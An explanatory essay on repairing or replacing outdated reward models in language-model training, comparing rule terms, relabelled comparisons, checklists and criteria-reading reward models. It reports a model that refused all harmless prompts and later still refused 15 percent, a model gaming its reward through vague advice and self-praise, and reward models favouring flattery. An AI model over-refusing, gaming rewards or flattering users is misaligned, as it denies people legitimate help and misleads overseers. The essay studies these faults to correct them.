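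Even at 76 percent accuracy, the judge gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and those errors could reflect an important preference that the rubric misses. A criterion in the rubric may also predict the reward model's choices without being the reason for them. A developer should treat each criterion as a hypothesis and test it on pairs that differ only on that criterion.

ARGO is a way to diagnose a reward model, but whether it can help repair one is not yet known. One could delete the line about confident tone and train on the edited rubric, but Sodhi and colleagues caution that it's unclear how reliably such edits remove a preference, or whether they lead to better-behaved models. They call for experiments that train on edited rubrics and check for new faults.

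### Repairing the comparisons

Mu and colleagues' first attempt produced a model that always refused, which shows how a small part of the data can cause a serious fault. The researchers had equal numbers of harmless prompts and prompts that called for a firm refusal. Each prompt that called for a refusal came with an ideal one, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so highly rated refusals outnumbered poorly rated ones by three to one.

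A reward model whose only input is whether a response is a refusal shows the effect in isolation. If refusals win three out of four comparisons with non-refusals, the model will learn to score them log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher on every prompt. The real reward model also took the prompt as input and was trained on plenty of helpfulness data, so its bias was weaker, but refusing was still an easy way for the language model to earn reward.

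To repair the data, the researchers replaced one less-than-ideal response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. This should have brought the ratio close to one to one. They then retrained the reward model and the language model, and the language model no longer refused everything.

The repair needed no new annotation, but the large language model trained on the repaired reward model, the one with current safety data from the earlier comparisons, still refused 15 percent of harmless prompts. Training on 50 stock refusals may have led the reward model to give stock refusals lower scores, while the language model could still write other refusals. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

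After a rule change, a developer also has to deal with comparisons that were correct when annotators made them. Adding new comparisons reduces the influence of the old ones but doesn't remove it. Suppose the old annotators chose the painkiller refusal 88 percent of the time, and an equal number of new annotators choose the careful answer 88 percent of the time. A reward model trained on both sets would score the two answers equally. Removing or relabeling the old comparisons would give the careful answer a 2-point lead.

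A language model can do the relabeling. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 written safety rules. For each pair of responses, their system picks five rules relevant to the prompt on which the responses differ most. A judge scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these labels. In January 2025, it had the highest safety score on the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of reward models, ahead of more than 160 others.

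With this approach, a developer could keep old response pairs and replace only their labels. But picking the rules with the largest gaps may also pick the judge's largest errors. The benchmark tests general safety judgments, so it doesn't show whether relabeling can reverse a preference that new rules forbid.

Repairs are also slow to check. Mu and colleagues found the always-refusing fault only after a full reinforcement-learning run. Improving a grader's instructions affects all the data at once, but improving annotators' instructions may mean discarding their earlier labels and collecting new ones.

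### Leaving the old scores out

If a rule can fully judge a response, the old reward model's score may add only noise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward, and the researchers trained with and without a reward model's score added to it. The program's reward worked better alone, and adding the score made the results noisier, especially the average across other tests.

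The reward model was still useful in training. The value function, a network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn, worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model. The language model had also learned from preference comparisons before this stage. If those comparisons had been outdated, leaving out the reward model's score would not have removed the habits they produced.

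A narrow reward can also leave other behavior unprotected. In the final run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The drop is small and the report doesn't include an explanation for it, but nothing in the reward would have prevented it.

Most behavior rules concern responses that no program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way and that learned reward models remain useful for it.

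*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a bolder claim. The researchers had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, then used the checklists to decide which of two responses was better. For comparison, they made the same decisions with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model directly on the resulting pairs:

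| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and checklists did best on both. The other two benchmarks compare responses to general requests. Skywork did better on these, with a lead of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. The lead is half as large on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, so part of it probably reflects longer responses.

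The title therefore overstates the result. Checklists gave the most consistent gains, but a good reward model still did best on the kind of general quality that would lead a developer to keep an old one. Neither reward model was outdated, and the experiment never added a checklist score to a reward model's score.

When the researchers used only specific criteria in early experiments, some models also wrote overviews of a response instead of the response itself. To stop this, the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist, that the model answer directly and in a suitable tone. This requirement provides a general judgment alongside the specific ones, as the overall rating does in Weng and colleagues' checklist system.

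On RewardBench's safety comparisons, checklist grading was right only 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent for the Skywork reward model and 90.5 percent for the ArmoRM reward model. It was also slow, taking 92 hours on eight graphics processors to grade the responses, while training each model took about three hours.

Mu and colleagues did a training run that left out the reward model's score on safety prompts. The run suggests that a developer can drop the reward model where the rules are thorough and keep it elsewhere.

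### Reward models that read the criteria

An ordinary reward model needs retraining whenever the preferences it should represent change. A developer could instead train one that takes written criteria as part of its input, then edit those criteria when the rules change.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early reward model that scores a response using both the prompt and a set of written principles. For the training data, a language model picked a winner from each pair of responses according to each principle. The researchers also reversed some principles at random. The same pair could then appear with a principle to be concise and a principle to avoid the point, with different winners, so the reward model had to use the principles to predict both results.

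During reinforcement learning, the language model learned three ways to raise its score without improving: giving high-level advice instead of a concrete solution, praising its own answers, and adding unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. The researchers wrote a new principle against each behavior and kept using the same reward model. They describe the new principles as markedly effective, though they had to notice each behavior before they could write a principle against it.

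The finished assistant scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.9 for Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on more than a million human comparisons. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the scores show only that the approach can produce a competitive assistant.

#### Criteria the reward model hasn't seen

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a reward model handles new criteria. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them, and tested it on the other 50. Four large language models produced the reference rankings by consensus, and human annotators removed rankings they considered wrong.

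| Model ranking the responses | Accuracy on the 50 new principles |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0–71.4% |
| Starting model | 71.3% |
| Same training, with the principles left out | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

A small model performed nearly as well as a much larger one. GPT-4.1's figure may be inflated, because it was one of the four models that supplied the correct rankings.

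Another test, on RM-Bench, is more informative about general traits. Its hard comparisons pair a short, correct answer with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting. An ordinary reward model of the same size as RewardAnything, from the Skywork series, was right on 89.3 percent of the easy comparisons but only 52.6 percent of the hard ones. RewardAnything, instructed to put accuracy above presentation, scored 89.4 and 84.4 percent. That single instruction was enough to limit the bias about presentation across mathematics, code, safety and chat.

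Only part of that came from the new training, since the starting model already scored 74.4 percent on the hard comparisons when given the same instruction. The ordinary reward models also received the instruction but had never learned to use one.

Yu and colleagues then used RewardAnything as the only reward for a chat model. Under a single new principle, the chat model was supposed to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training on 2,000 prompts, it refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and offered alternatives in more of its necessary refusals. A model trained with a Skywork reward model did worse on both measures.

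Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing behavior rules by editing text. But RewardAnything had learned no old human preferences that new rules would have to override, because language models produced all its training labels. A developer who switches to such a reward model loses anything that people's comparisons captured but nobody wrote down. Each score also takes longer, because the model reasons in writing first. Without that step, accuracy on the new principles fell to 73.9 percent.

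Some newer systems rewrite their own criteria during training. Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift, so a developer with official behavior rules would probably want a person to approve each change.

### Should a developer retrain if weighting works?

Suppose the rule terms already produce good test results. The old reward model may still be worth replacing.

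One reason is that no finite list of rules covers some conflicts. A rule against flattery can apply to every topic, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward based on sycophancy scores. But the grader has to recognize flattery in all its forms, including a review that leaves out the worst problem. When the grader misses a case, the old reward model still rewards telling users what they like to hear.

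Another reason is that reinforcement learning searches for exceptions. In the painkiller example with a rule weight of 4, suppose there are many ways to avoid stating the dose, and the old reward model's margins in favor of them follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Each has about a 2 percent chance of a margin above 4, which would outweigh the rule. With 100 independent ways, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one has such a margin. A test on a few prepared refusals would probably miss it, but training samples many responses and reinforces whatever scores highest.

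This argument has limits. Under the same bell curve, the largest margin averages about 5.2 among a thousand such responses and about 6.9 among a million, so a moderately larger weight would outweigh nearly all of them. The KL penalty also protects against rare responses. With β at 0.5, a response that starts out a thousand times less likely than the careful answer needs a lead of about 3.5 points to become equally common. The danger is greater if the reward model's errors on unusual responses are much larger than a bell curve predicts, and its training data cover those responses worst.

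The most persuasive reason to retrain the old reward model is that its scores become less reliable as the language model changes. This is why Meta kept retraining Llama 2-Chat's reward models, and Sun and colleagues cite other research that needed weekly updates. Rule terms don't solve this problem because they only add judgments about the stated criteria, and everything else still depends on the old score. A developer who keeps training new models will probably have to replace the reward model eventually, even if the rules never change again.

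Retraining also takes time and effort, though computing is usually a small part of that. Collecting comparisons takes weeks, while *Tulu 3* reports that training its final 8-billion-parameter reward model took nine hours on eight processors. The reinforcement-learning run that followed took 65 hours, also on eight.

The developer may also lose good judgments about quality. If the conflict concerns only a few topics, the developer can keep most of the old comparisons. Mu and colleagues, for example, changed only part of the 1 percent of comparisons that dealt with safety. Rule terms can also handle such local conflicts. A general trait such as flattery may have influenced comparisons on every subject, so correcting them means reviewing the whole collection. Retraining therefore takes the most work for general traits, where rule terms are least dependable.

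A new reward model can also be worse than the old one. The new reward model used to train the always-refusing assistant had current safety data, but even after the repair, it led to a lower F1 without rule terms than the outdated one. Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee better training results either. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, both reward models predicted preferences on RewardBench better overall than checklists did, but training on their choices gave less consistent gains.

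A sensible course is to add rule terms right away, keep them while preparing a new reward model, and switch to it only if it does better in an actual training run. None of these studies compares outweighing, repairing and replacing the same outdated reward model, so the ratings below are judgments based on separate experiments.

| Old reward model's relation to the revised rules | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
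|---|---|---|
| Silent: no consistent preference | Add rule terms, or leave the old score out on prompts that the rules cover thoroughly | Fairly strong for rule terms in safety training, including human evaluation by Mu and colleagues; weaker for leaving the score out, which rests on one run with automated measures |
| Opposed on known prompts | Fit rule terms to the old scores, then correct the comparisons and retrain if conflicts remain | Moderate: one run with outdated data, and one data repair that ended total refusal but left the model overcautious |
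| Opposed through a general trait | Identify the trait with ARGO and targeted pairs, use a broad rule term for the time being, and retrain on corrected comparisons or switch to a reward model that reads the criteria | Weak: Yu and colleagues controlled a bias about presentation with one instruction, but nobody tested an outdated reward model this way |
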